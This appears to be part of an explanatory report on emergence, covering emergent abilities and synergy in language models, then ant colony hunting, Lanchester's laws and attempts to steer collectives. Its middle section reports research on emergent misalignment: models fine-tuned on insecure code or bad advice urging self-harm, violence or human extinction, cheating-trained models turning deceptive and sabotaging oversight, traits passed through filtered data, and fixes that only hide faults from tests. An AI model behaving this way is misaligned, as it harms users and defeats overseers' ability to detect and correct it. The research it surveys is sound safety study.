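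I wouldn't say this makes the jumps unreal, because they matter to someone who needs all ten steps.

Many real jobs are all-or-nothing. For example, a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. Still, the objection does show that developers could have predicted some of these abilities if they had known which steps to measure while the overall score was still zero.

The dispute remains unresolved. According to Krakauer and colleagues, other studies question how widely the smoothing works. Another line of research attributes the jumps to predictable improvements in how well bigger models use examples in the prompt and follow instructions. Riedl and Rosas treat the scoring problem as a reason to drop this meaning of "emergent" and measure synergy instead, because synergy does not depend on how anyone scores a test.

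Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think both sides were wrong to look for emergence in the shape of a performance curve. A program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergent. They say emergence requires a change inside the network that allows a new, simpler description of what it does. Engineers, for example, can describe water by its pressure and flow, without tracking molecules, and still predict what it will do.

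They also distinguish two ways complicated behaviour can arise. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its simple atoms are arranged in a simple pattern. A language model has absorbed a vast amount of human writing, with every weight adjusted individually. The more knowledge that writing already contains, the less of the model's behaviour has to be explained by emergence.

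One of the better candidates that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it a board, but they found a representation of one in its internal activity. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

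They accept that language models may have emergent capabilities but consider emergent *intelligence* unproven, because they take intelligence to mean doing "more with less". They wrote this before GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about sums, a result that is hard to dismiss as mere calculation. Still, most of Epoch AI's expensive attempts failed, so the result does not meet their standard of doing more with less.

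Their definition implies that if a network's behaviour has a simple higher-level description, engineers can use that description to control it, just as a plumber works with pressure. Control is harder when the behaviour has no description much shorter than the network's weights.

### A synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked inside networks for synergy, the information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. For most models, the parts were attention heads, small units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers gave the models prompts ranging from grammar corrections to imaginative writing, and recorded the strength of each head's output at every token of a 100-token answer. They then calculated, for pairs of heads, how much of the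 information that persisted from one token to the next was synergistic and how much was redundant.

Heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic, while those near the input and output were mainly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. To find out whether it came from the architecture, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-1B from different points in its training. The pattern was absent from the earliest copies and formed gradually during training. The division of labour between the layers therefore came from training, although the developers had fixed the layers themselves in advance.

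The researchers then switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. This order changed these probabilities more than a random order did. In a second test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the models mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise hit the most synergistic heads and least when it hit the most redundant ones.

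They also tried improving a small mathematics model by training only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of half made no significant difference.

These tests show that the heads matter, but less clearly why. Synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers, so a comparison with heads picked at random from the whole network cannot separate the effect of synergy from the effect of position. The measure also reduces each head's output to one number and considers only pairs, so it would miss a three-way effect like that of the three coins. (Rosas and Riedl point out the restriction to pairs, and Rosas is also an author of the original study.) Finding the core shows an engineer where damage would do the most harm, but that is little help in removing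 one unwanted habit and leaving the rest alone.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. They called the effect emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the training data as 6,000 ordinary requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, such as one that let an attacker insert commands into a database. None of the examples mentioned the flaws or expressed a wish to do harm.

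The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some of its answers the model urged users to give themselves electric shocks, proposed violence as a way to make money fast, and argued for wiping out the human race.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. About 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were about 50 per cent of those from the newer GPT-4.1. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the figure was only 4.7 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and got 6.6 per cent, with a margin of error that includes the original figure.

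A control model trained on the same requests with secure code did not show the effect, so the flaws in the code were responsible, not the extra training or the subject of programming. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, training four open models on either subtly harmful or sound answers about medicine, law and security. Training on the harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent, compared with at most 0.4 per cent (one answer in 240) for the sound ones.

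In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects as harmless as car maintenance. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model saw no bad examples and received only a score that favoured wrong answers. This is surprising because, as Turing pointed out, rewards give a pupil little information. A few thousand scores could hardly describe a malicious character in detail. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the scores only need to select something the model already contains.

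### Where the villain comes from

The leading explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, because the text it learns to predict is full of them. Fine-tuning on bad advice then rewards the model for imitating the sort of character who gives bad advice, since this lowers the loss on the narrow task. But the model also picks up that character's other habits.

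To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and looked for features that had become more active. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, the misalignment fell. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in some reasoning models' written working.

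Vetter and colleagues found much the same in open models, where strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did, so the form of the training text matters as well as its content.

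OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens some features, and that strengthening those again can re-align a model. Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method matters. When they trained a general-purpose Qwen model on insecure code, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned if they trained only a small set of add-on weights, a common way to save money, but only 0.3 per cent were if they trained all the weights. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the explanation remains contested, partly because each account rests on different models, data and training methods.

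It is also unclear whether "aim" is the right word for what these models acquire. The standard test has eight questions, and a model that talks about ruling the world has not tried to do it. The talk may be closer to playing a role than to having a plan. Some evidence does go beyond talk. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on coding problems, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

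Either way, the results are hard to reconcile with Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. In a sense, the people who wrote the stories put the villains in. But the developers did not specify them, and the person who supplied the insecure code need not have known they were there.

### What developers can foresee and repair

Developers can forecast a model's loss better than any other quantity. Scaling laws relate average loss to the model's size and the amount of training text, so a company can estimate the loss before paying to train the model. But because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, developers can't tell from it whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers, let alone whether it will recommend robbing a bank.

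Inspecting the training data helps up to a point. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but with code it took 75 per cent. But some harmful data looks harmless to a person reading it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned.

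Misalignment can sometimes be predicted or detected early. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. Drake and Eberstadt devised a measure that correctly ranked four harmful datasets by how much misalignment each would cause, although a random ranking would be right one time in 24. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

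All these researchers knew what they were looking for, but developers often do not. Wang and colleagues describe a case from their own company, OpenAI, which had trained an internal version of GPT-4o without safety data. The model recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and nobody knew about this until the researchers came across it.

Developers can sometimes correct a fault quickly once they have found it. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on 120 correct health answers reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not return to their original levels.

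Rao and colleagues cast doubt on how general such quick recoveries are. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, it recovered after only 40 safe examples and then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Because they used a single model, their finding does not overturn the OpenAI result, but it suggests that some apparent repairs depend on superficial features of the data.

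Prevention may work better than repair in some cases. In a method called inoculation, developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, this cut misaligned answers after insecure-code training from 4.75 per cent to zero. But when they tried to prevent misalignment by steering a model away from the harmful persona while training it on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent.

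Checking whether a repair has worked is difficult. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models after training on 13 harmful datasets, and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often differed greatly in what they did wrong, so the overall rate can fall while one behaviour does not improve. They also report that some published remedies only conceal the fault, so the models pass the standard tests but still misbehave in particular contexts. A developer who does not know which contexts trigger the misbehaviour has no obvious way to test for it.

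## How do ant colonies overcome animals far larger than an ant?

A worker of the South American ant *Azteca andreae* weighs 1.4 milligrams, yet colonies catch locusts more than 13,000 times that weight. A colony clearly exceeds its parts, though it has no program or maker to exceed.

The usual explanation, that ants work together, covers two different achievements. Ants overpower a locust mostly by force of numbers. Groups of ants can also move a load through a maze that almost no ant can solve alone, and force doesn't explain that.

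### From one ant to a thousand

An ant colony has no commander. Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* explains that the queen lays eggs but does not lead troops or organise work, and that each worker knows little. According to Gordon's *The Ecology of Collective Behavior* (2014), simple cues, mostly chemical, regulate how social insects forage, maintain their nests and reproduce.

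Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford, has studied how harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest regulate their foraging. They collect scattered seeds, each small enough for one ant to carry, so a scent trail would be of little use. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models what determines how many ants go out. Returning foragers briefly touch antennae with ants waiting in the nest, and a waiting ant is more likely to leave when these contacts are frequent. When seeds are plentiful, foragers find them quickly and return sooner, so contacts become more frequent and more ants leave. Fewer leave when seeds are scarce, so the colony adjusts its foraging to the food supply without any ant needing to know how much food there is.

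A longhorn crazy ant that finds food too heavy to carry alone lays a trail of pheromone, a scent that draws other ants from the nest, according to *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023). In many ant species, the recruits add their own scent, which brings still more recruits. This positive feedback can be very fast. If every ant at the food brought one more each minute, a single ant would become 1,024 in ten minutes. Real growth slows as the scent evaporates and the nest runs out of idle workers.

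### Getting hold of the prey

The ant *Azteca andreae* hunts on *Cecropia* trees. *Arboreal Ants Use the “Velcro® Principle” to Capture Very Large Prey* (Dejean, Leroy and colleagues, 2010) describes its method, based on observations of colonies in French Guiana. The ants line up side by side under the edges of the leaves with their jaws open. The researchers estimated that about 8,350 of them were waiting on a tree with ten leaves.

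When a grasshopper lands in the middle of a leaf, the vibrations alarm the three to ten nearest ants, which drive it towards the edge. The ants there seize it, flip it under the leaf and pull its limbs in different directions for four to ten minutes, while other workers fill the gaps in the line. The ants caught 49 of the 50 grasshoppers that the researchers dropped onto leaves. The largest prey recorded in the study was a locust 10.5 centimetres long that weighed 18.61 grams, 13,350 times as much as a worker.

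Dejean and colleagues compare this to a group of 70-kilogram men catching something that weighs 934.5 tons. The comparison makes the ants' feat seem more impressive than it is, because small animals are strong for their weight even when they are alone. A muscle's strength depends roughly on its cross-section, while an animal's weight depends on its volume. An ant scaled up to 100 times its length would be about 10,000 times as strong but a million times as heavy, so it could barely carry itself.

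To measure how much one ant could hold, the researchers glued threads to weights and offered the loose ends to single ants on a vertical part of a leaf. The best held 8 grams, or 5,714 times an ant's weight, for at least five seconds. The record locust weighed only a little over twice as much as one ant could hold. The comparison isn't exact, because a locust kicks, but it suggests that the colony helps mainly by gripping the prey from several sides at once and holding on until it is dead or stunned.

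Some of the colony's strength also comes from the leaf it hunts on. The underside of a *Cecropia obtusa* leaf is covered in fine hairs, and the ants' hooked claws catch in them like Velcro. Single ants held weights much less often on smooth plastic than on the leaf. In another test, groups of 12 to 15 ants caught large young locusts more often on *C. obtusa* than groups of the same size did on two trees with less downy leaves.

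Other ants take prey that is smaller relative to their own weight. African weaver ants usually take prey 20 to 50 times their weight, though in one exceptional case they took a small bird that had fallen to the ground and weighed 580 times as much as a worker. *Allomerus* ants, which build a trap full of holes along a branch, take prey up to 1,800 times their weight.

Army ants go looking for prey in large groups. A *Scientific American* writer saw African driver ants, a kind of army ant, sweep through a forest in Ghana in a carpet about 30 metres wide. A driver ant that meets prey has helpers right behind it, while a scout from another species has to go home for help, which gives the prey time to leave. In Asia, marauder ants also divide the labour by size. The smallest workers grab the enemy and hold it until larger ones, some of them 500 times as heavy, arrive to kill it.

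The same writer once saw driver ants in Gabon eat a snared antelope alive. Vertebrates can usually outrun ants, but the snare held this one in place, as the leaf holds prey for *Azteca*.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers should matter in a battle. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* gives his equations, which the Russian Osipov found independently at about the same time. Let m be the number of ants and n the number of their opponents. Each ant kills opponents at a rate a, and each opponent kills ants at a rate b. If everyone can attack at once, the numbers change like this:

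dm/dt = −b·n

dn/dt = −a·m

Multiply the first line by a·m and the second by b·n, and both right-hand sides become −ab·mn. This means that a·m² and b·n² always fall by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes during the battle. The side that starts with the larger value wins, and the sides are evenly matched when

a·m² = b·n²

This is Lanchester's square law. An army's strength grows in proportion to the quality of its soldiers but with the square of their number.

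When ants fight one large animal, n starts at 1 and then represents the fraction of the animal's strength that is left. Suppose the animal kills one ant per second, while a single ant would need a million seconds of undisturbed biting, or about eleven and a half days, to kill the animal. The animal is then a million times as strong as an ant. The square law gives m² = 1,000,000, so 1,000 ants are an even match for it.

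If the ants have to fight one at a time, and each bites for a second and does a millionth of the damage needed before it dies, it takes a million ants to overcome the animal. This is the linear law, a·m = b·n, and it applies wherever the attackers can't attack together, such as in a narrow tunnel.

| Ants at the start | If all attack at once | If they fight one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | All die; the animal keeps 87% of its strength | All die; it keeps 99.95% |
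| 1,000 | Both sides are wiped out | All die; it keeps 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 268 ants die and the animal loses | All die; it keeps 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 50 ants die and the animal loses | All die; it keeps 99% |
| 2,000,000 | Almost no ants die and the animal loses | 1,000,000 ants die and the animal loses |

A thousand ants attacking together do a thousand times as much damage as the same ants attacking one at a time. The group exceeds the sum of its parts even though each ant only has to bite. The animal can kill only so many ants per second, so adding ants increases both the number biting and how long each one survives, on average, to bite. Sending more ants even reduces the number that die.

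### One animal is not an army

Lanchester was modelling gunfire, and some of his assumptions seem odd for a single animal. His equations assume the animal weakens gradually as it is wounded. If it instead fights at full strength until it collapses, it kills all 1,000 ants in 1,000 seconds, and they do only half the damage needed to stop it. An even match would then take about 1,414 ants.

Limited space is a bigger problem. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, note that a second attacker may help a great deal, but later ones probably add less and less. If only 200 ants fit on our animal at a time, with others replacing the dead, and it fights at full strength to the end, the ants now need about 5,100 to match it. The less room there is, the closer the number needed gets to a million.

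Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also argue that in close combat, losses should depend on the size of both groups. An animal that rolls over crushes more ants if more of them are on its back. If its kills rise in direct proportion to the number of ants, the extra ants no longer prolong the fight, and the linear law applies instead of the square law. Strong animals are also usually well protected as well as dangerous. They conclude that numbers generally matter less, relative to individual strength, in animal fights than in Lanchester's battles.

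The animal can also escape, but the equations assume a fight to the death, an assumption the modeller Joshua Epstein criticised even for human armies. Ants that hunt locusts probably spend most of their effort stopping the prey from jumping away.

Finally, the ants may be unable to hurt the animal at all. If a is zero, a·m² is zero however large m is. Honeybees face almost the same problem with the giant hornet. *Identification of kakusei, a Nuclear Non-Coding RNA, as an Immediate Early Gene* explains that the hornet's outer shell is too hard for their stings. The hornets often destroy colonies of European honeybees in Japan.

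Japanese honeybees have lived with the hornet for far longer and use heat instead. When a hornet tries to enter the hive, more than 500 workers pack themselves around it in a ball and vibrate their flight muscles. According to *Detection of Neural Activity in the Brains of Japanese Honeybee Workers*, the temperature inside quickly rises to almost 47°C and stays high for about 20 minutes. The bees can survive this heat, but the hornet dies within 30 to 60 minutes of the ball forming. *Hornets and Honey Bees* adds that the ball deprives the hornet of oxygen and raises carbon dioxide levels, and that the number of bees varies with the enemy, from fewer than 100 for one smaller species to over 400 or 500 for the giant hornet.

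The heat ball works only because the bees trap one another's heat, and because there happens to be a temperature that kills hornets and spares bees. Lanchester's laws don't describe this, since five hundred bees that took turns warming the hornet would achieve nothing, as each bee's heat would escape. *Lethality of Honey Bee Stings to Heavily Armored Hornets* notes that heat-balling typically works against hornets that share the bees' native range. Italian honeybees also try it on *Vespa velutina*, which comes from elsewhere, but with little effect.

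### What happens when ants fight

Biologists took up Lanchester's laws in 1993, when Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed that army ants exploit the square law by attacking en masse. They proposed that slave-making ants, which raid other species' nests for young to raise as workers, instead fight one-on-one. These raiders are strong fighters but greatly outnumbered. Some of them release a "propaganda" chemical that throws the defenders into disarray, so the defenders can't gang up and the raiders win a series of duels.

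This fits the theory well but doesn't test it. Ten years later, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no study of nonhuman animals that had tested whether the equations predict the number of deaths. They added that data from human wars generally do not support the square law, even where concentrated attacks were possible.

In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) directly tested the prediction that numbers should matter more on open ground. They first tested it in the video game *Age of Empires II*. On an open map, a small army of strong knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen. On a map where water split the ground into channels, nine knights could beat up to 70.

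The researchers then staged battles between real ants. Each battle pitted 20 Australian meat ants, which are about 8 millimetres long and won every one-on-one fight, against between 5 and 200 Argentine ants, which are about 2 millimetres long. The simple arena was a bare plastic container, and the complex one had narrow wooden strips glued to its floor. *Ant warfare* (2023) reports that fewer meat ants died in the complex arenas, as the theory predicts.

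But Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles* reports that every Argentine ant died in every battle, even when they outnumbered the meat ants ten to one. By the square law, 200 Argentine ants should match 20 meat ants if a meat ant is 100 times as strong. So either a meat ant is more than 100 times as strong or numbers matter less than the square law predicts, and the experiment doesn't show which. Although the experiment is good evidence that terrain matters, it only weakly supports the exact formula.

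Outside the laboratory, Argentine ants do overrun larger native species, helped by almost endless reinforcements. *Scientific American* puts their number at a few million in an average suburban garden in California. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that cleared, open ground helps them too.

Large numbers can also be a disadvantage. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, a review of conflicts between animal groups, finds that the larger group usually wins, but that vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out over more ground, and spread-out groups were less likely to win. An ant colony partly avoids this problem because its scent trails lead the workers to the right place.

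### The piano movers

Carrying a large load home takes force, and getting it around obstacles also takes something like problem-solving. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had longhorn crazy ants and people move a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious first move is wrong, and the T fits through only if the solvers turn it in a particular, roundabout sequence.

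The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. The ants worked alone or in groups of about 7 or about 80, and they pulled the T because it smelled of food. The people worked alone, in groups of 6 to 9 or in larger groups of up to 26. Some human groups could talk, while others had to keep silent and wear masks and sunglasses so that, like the ants, they could communicate only by pulling.

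Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives these approximate success rates from the paper:

| Solvers | Result |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half succeeded eventually |
| About 80 ants | All succeeded, given enough tries |
| One person | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People who could talk | About 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
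| People who could not | About 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

The rows for ants and people use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. On average the people did better, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. The important difference is that ants improved greatly in groups, while people who could talk improved slightly at best and people in silent groups did much worse than people alone.

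Strength can't account for the ants' improvement, because a single ant had a T scaled to its size. Dreyer and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model that reproduces the ants' performance. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds, it pulls in whichever direction the load is already moving. When 80 ants do this, no single newcomer can change the load's course, so the load keeps going, slides along a wall and eventually reaches an opening. A load carried by only seven ants wanders and gets stuck in dead ends.

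The researchers call this persistence a short-term memory. It is a good example of emergence, because the movement a moment ago affects the movement now without any ant having to remember anything. The ants in the model only pull towards home and then follow the group, with no calculation or strategy. The press release from the researchers' institute, Weizmann's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), therefore overstates the finding when it describes the groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner".

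An earlier experiment also showed that the group does more than average what its members know. When an obstacle blocks the way to the nest, the load starts to swing from side to side, which helps it get around. The swing comes from conflict between the forces in the group. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) showed that averaging the pulls of ants that all know the way home could not produce it.

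The silent people also went along with the crowd, but this didn't help them. They tended to agree quickly on the most obvious move, perhaps because each person chose what others seemed likely to choose. Talking prevented this but took time. People have more ideas than ants do about how to solve the puzzle, so they have more to disagree about. Putting clever members together does not automatically produce a cleverer group, which also matters for groups of AI agents.

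The colony is also not always cleverer than the ant. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) observes that even the most complex colony-level mechanisms known at the time are simple compared with the brain circuits that guide a single ant home. The group relies on those circuits too. Ofer Feinerman, who led the puzzle study, said in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, a page on the EU research news site CORDIS, that ants using only their collective approach would get stuck in dead ends. Individual ants that know the way to the nest free the stuck load.

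### Death spirals and anteaters

The rules that make a colony effective can also kill its members. Army ants are nearly blind and follow the scent of the ants in front. If rain or an obstacle cuts a party off from the main column, its leaders may come across their own trail and follow it. The ants then walk in a circle, and every lap strengthens the scent. The American naturalist William Beebe described a circle in British Guiana in 1921 that was about 370 metres round and took each ant two and a half hours to complete. Unless something breaks the loop, the ants keep walking until they die of exhaustion, because each one is following its usual rule correctly and can't tell that the rule has stopped working.

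A large animal can live off colonies without defeating one, as anteaters do. A giant anteater opens a nest, licks up insects for about a minute or less, and leaves before the defenders have gathered in force. By moving from nest to nest, it eats tens of thousands of ants and termites a day. Its thick skin and long tongue help, but so does leaving early, because recruitment takes time. In the earlier example, where the number of ants doubles every minute, an ant has 1,023 helpers after ten minutes but only one after the first.

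Slave-making ants, with their propaganda chemical, attack the signals. In both cases the invader beats the colony by preventing its numbers from coming together, without having to be stronger than the whole. (People who want to control ants have weaknesses of this kind to work with as well.)

### Aims and foresight

Ant colonies are good evidence that weak members can form a strong whole, provided they can attack together, their efforts add up, and the opponent can't simply walk away. Treating the colony as a mind with plans of its own goes further than this evidence.

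The best evidence for foresight comes from longhorn crazy ants. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman, 2025) reports that while some ants carry a large piece of food, others clear small debris from the path between the load and the nest, so the load arrives sooner. The researchers call this goal-directed behaviour, and in a sense it is, since the ants remove obstacles before the load reaches them. But something can serve a goal without planning, as a thermostat does, and an ant can clear debris without knowing that there is a load. A rule as simple as "near a busy trail, move small objects out of the way" might be enough.

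The colony's apparent common purpose is a product of evolution too. Lymbery and colleagues point out that worker ants are sterile, so their evolutionary future depends on the colony. Over millions of years, natural selection has favoured colonies whose workers fight for them. Even so, the unity is incomplete, and workers of some species try to lay their own eggs and are stopped. A newly assembled group of agents has no such history, so any aim its members share must have come from somewhere else, such as their instructions or training.

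There is also no sign that ants care who controls them. Marauder ants of every size will attack an entomologist who digs up their nest, but they would bite someone who wanted to destroy the colony just the same. So we can't infer from ants whether an AI system would resist its operators. Ants are no reason for reassurance either, because an AI agent, unlike an ant, can read about its situation and make a plan on its own.

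## Can people steer a collective whose behaviour nobody designed?

In the blog post *Emergence and Control*, meanderingmoose (2020) uses whirlpools to argue that people will find intelligent machines easier to create than to control. Anyone can make a whirlpool by dropping a rock into a stream, but few people could make one exactly 3 centimetres wide, because that requires knowing how the shape of the rock and the speed and depth of the water combine. According to the post, controlling the width alone is as hard as controlling the whole flow, since every part of the flow affects every other part and both tasks therefore need a complete model.

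The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt worries about systems that respond to attempts to control them. When a city builds a highway to relieve congestion, the new road attracts more drivers and the jams come back. During the Covid pandemic, falling case numbers made people less careful, which pushed the numbers up again. Steinhardt calls these complex adaptive systems, meaning they have many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings, and he thinks neural networks are another example.

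The claim about the 3-centimetre whirlpool is too strong. Suppose there is a sluice gate upstream and someone with a ruler. One turn of the gate changes the diameter by s centimetres, and the operator makes k turns for every centimetre of error, closing the gate when the whirlpool is too wide and opening it when it is too narrow. After each correction,

new error = (1 − k·s) × old error

The error shrinks as long as k·s is between 0 and 2. Suppose the operator makes 4 turns per centimetre of error (k = 4) and the whirlpool starts 1 centimetre too wide. If s is 0.1, the error falls to 0.6 and then to 0.36. If s is 0.3, it goes to −0.2 and then to 0.04. The operator succeeds in both cases without knowing which value of s is right or having any equation for the flow. But if s is 0.6, the error goes to −1.4, then to 1.96, and keeps growing. So the operator has to know which way the gate works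 and roughly how strongly, which is far less than a complete model of the stream.

The post allows for cruder methods, such as putting barriers behind the rock, and expects people to manage intelligent machines as they manage each other, with laws, rewards and punishments. People still disagree about how much crude methods can achieve. Steinhardt's argument is harder to answer with the example of a sluice gate, because drivers, unlike the stream, may not respond in the same way every time.

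People have tried to steer real collectives in at least four ways. They have replaced some members, sent something through the collective's internal channels, changed how members interact, and put limits on the collective as a whole.

### Robots among the cockroaches

In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) used cockroaches' preference for company to counteract their preference for the dark.

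Researchers put groups of either 16 cockroaches or 12 cockroaches and 4 small robots in a round arena one metre across, with two plastic discs to shelter under, and filmed each group for three hours. They wrapped the robots in paper carrying the scent of male cockroaches, at the same strength as on a live insect.

No cockroach compares the shelters or follows a leader. Each wanders about until it comes across a shelter, then stays longer if the shelter is dark and if others are already there. In the researchers' model, a cockroach leaves a shelter at the rate

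Q = θ / (1 + ρ·((x + β·r)/S)ⁿ)

Here x is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, r is the number of robots, and S is how many cockroaches the shelter can hold. The rate θ is lower for a darker shelter, ρ and n set how much company matters, and β is how much a robot counts compared with a cockroach. If we use simple values instead of the measured ones, n = 2, β = 1 and ρ = S² give Q = θ / (1 + (x + r)²). A cockroach on its own then leaves at the rate θ/2. With four robots it leaves at θ/26, so it stays 13 times as long on average, and its presence makes the next arrival likely to stay longer too.

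When one shelter was lighter than the other, groups of cockroaches without robots settled on a shelter in 22 of 30 trials and picked the darker one 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then programmed the robots to prefer the lighter shelter, and the mixed groups chose it in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 27 per cent for cockroaches alone.

In the other 39 per cent, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark. The robots also responded to company, because Halloy and colleagues wanted them to take part in the decision and not just act as a lure. The researchers controlled the group only by changing the odds, and this took enough robots to make up a quarter of it. Ants might be harder to steer. Halloy told *Scientific American*, in "Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds", that cockroaches suited the test better than ants or bees because cockroach societies are less elaborate.

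### Poison that ants share

A fire-ant colony can lose many foragers and replace them, so killing the ants that people see does little good. But those foragers carry food home, and workers pass it from mouth to mouth until it reaches the larvae and the queen. Bait relies on this food sharing. Williams explained at a symposium on fire ants that bait consists of a food that attracts ants, a poison, and a granular carrier that people can scatter over large areas. The poison has to work slowly so that foragers live long enough to bring it home and share it. Some baits instead use a growth regulator, which stops the young from maturing, so the colony dwindles as its existing workers die.

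*Eradication of two incursions of the Red Imported Fire Ant in Queensland* (Wylie, Jennings et al., 2016) describes a programme in which this lever both succeeded and failed. In 2001, people in Brisbane found two genetically separate populations of red imported fire ants, one around the port and the other around Richlands, a suburb in the south-west. Australia's governments gave the programme over 400 staff and A$123 million to eradicate both by June 2006. Workers spread corn grit soaked in soybean oil and poison by hand, from quad bikes and from helicopters.

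The authorities treated 14,000 hectares at the port, including a 2-kilometre margin around every property known to have ants. Helicopters dropped bait 12 times between November 2001 and April 2004. Searchers found the last nest in February 2005. The programme has tested the genes of every colony it has sampled since, and none has matched the port population. The authorities lifted the port's restrictions in December 2012.

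Richlands got the same treatment at first, and by the end of 2004 searchers were finding few new colonies there. In June 2006 the programme cut its workforce from 367 to 164, as planned. The next year it found a landfill with an estimated 90,000 colonies or more, and further infestations at old mine sites outside the restricted area. An independent review concluded in 2009 that the methods then in use could not eradicate the ants. *Red imported fire ant*, a case study by the Invasive Species Council, an Australian campaign group, attributes the failure to incomplete mapping, which left part of the invaded area untreated, and reports that the invaded area doubled between 2004 and 2010.

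There is no sign that the poison worked less well at Richlands than at the port. Bait spreads by itself within a colony but not between colonies, so people still have to cover all the ground. The programme judged its progress by the number of colonies it found, which depends on where people look. A low count meant that few ants were left at the port, but at Richlands it meant only that few were left in the places that had been searched.

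*Eradicating fire ants is still possible, but we have to choose now*, in The Conversation, put the cost of the mistake since 2001 at A$330 million and reported advice to spend another A$380 million over ten years. The eradication programme was still running when Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin (2021) assessed it for its steering committee in *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review August 2021*.

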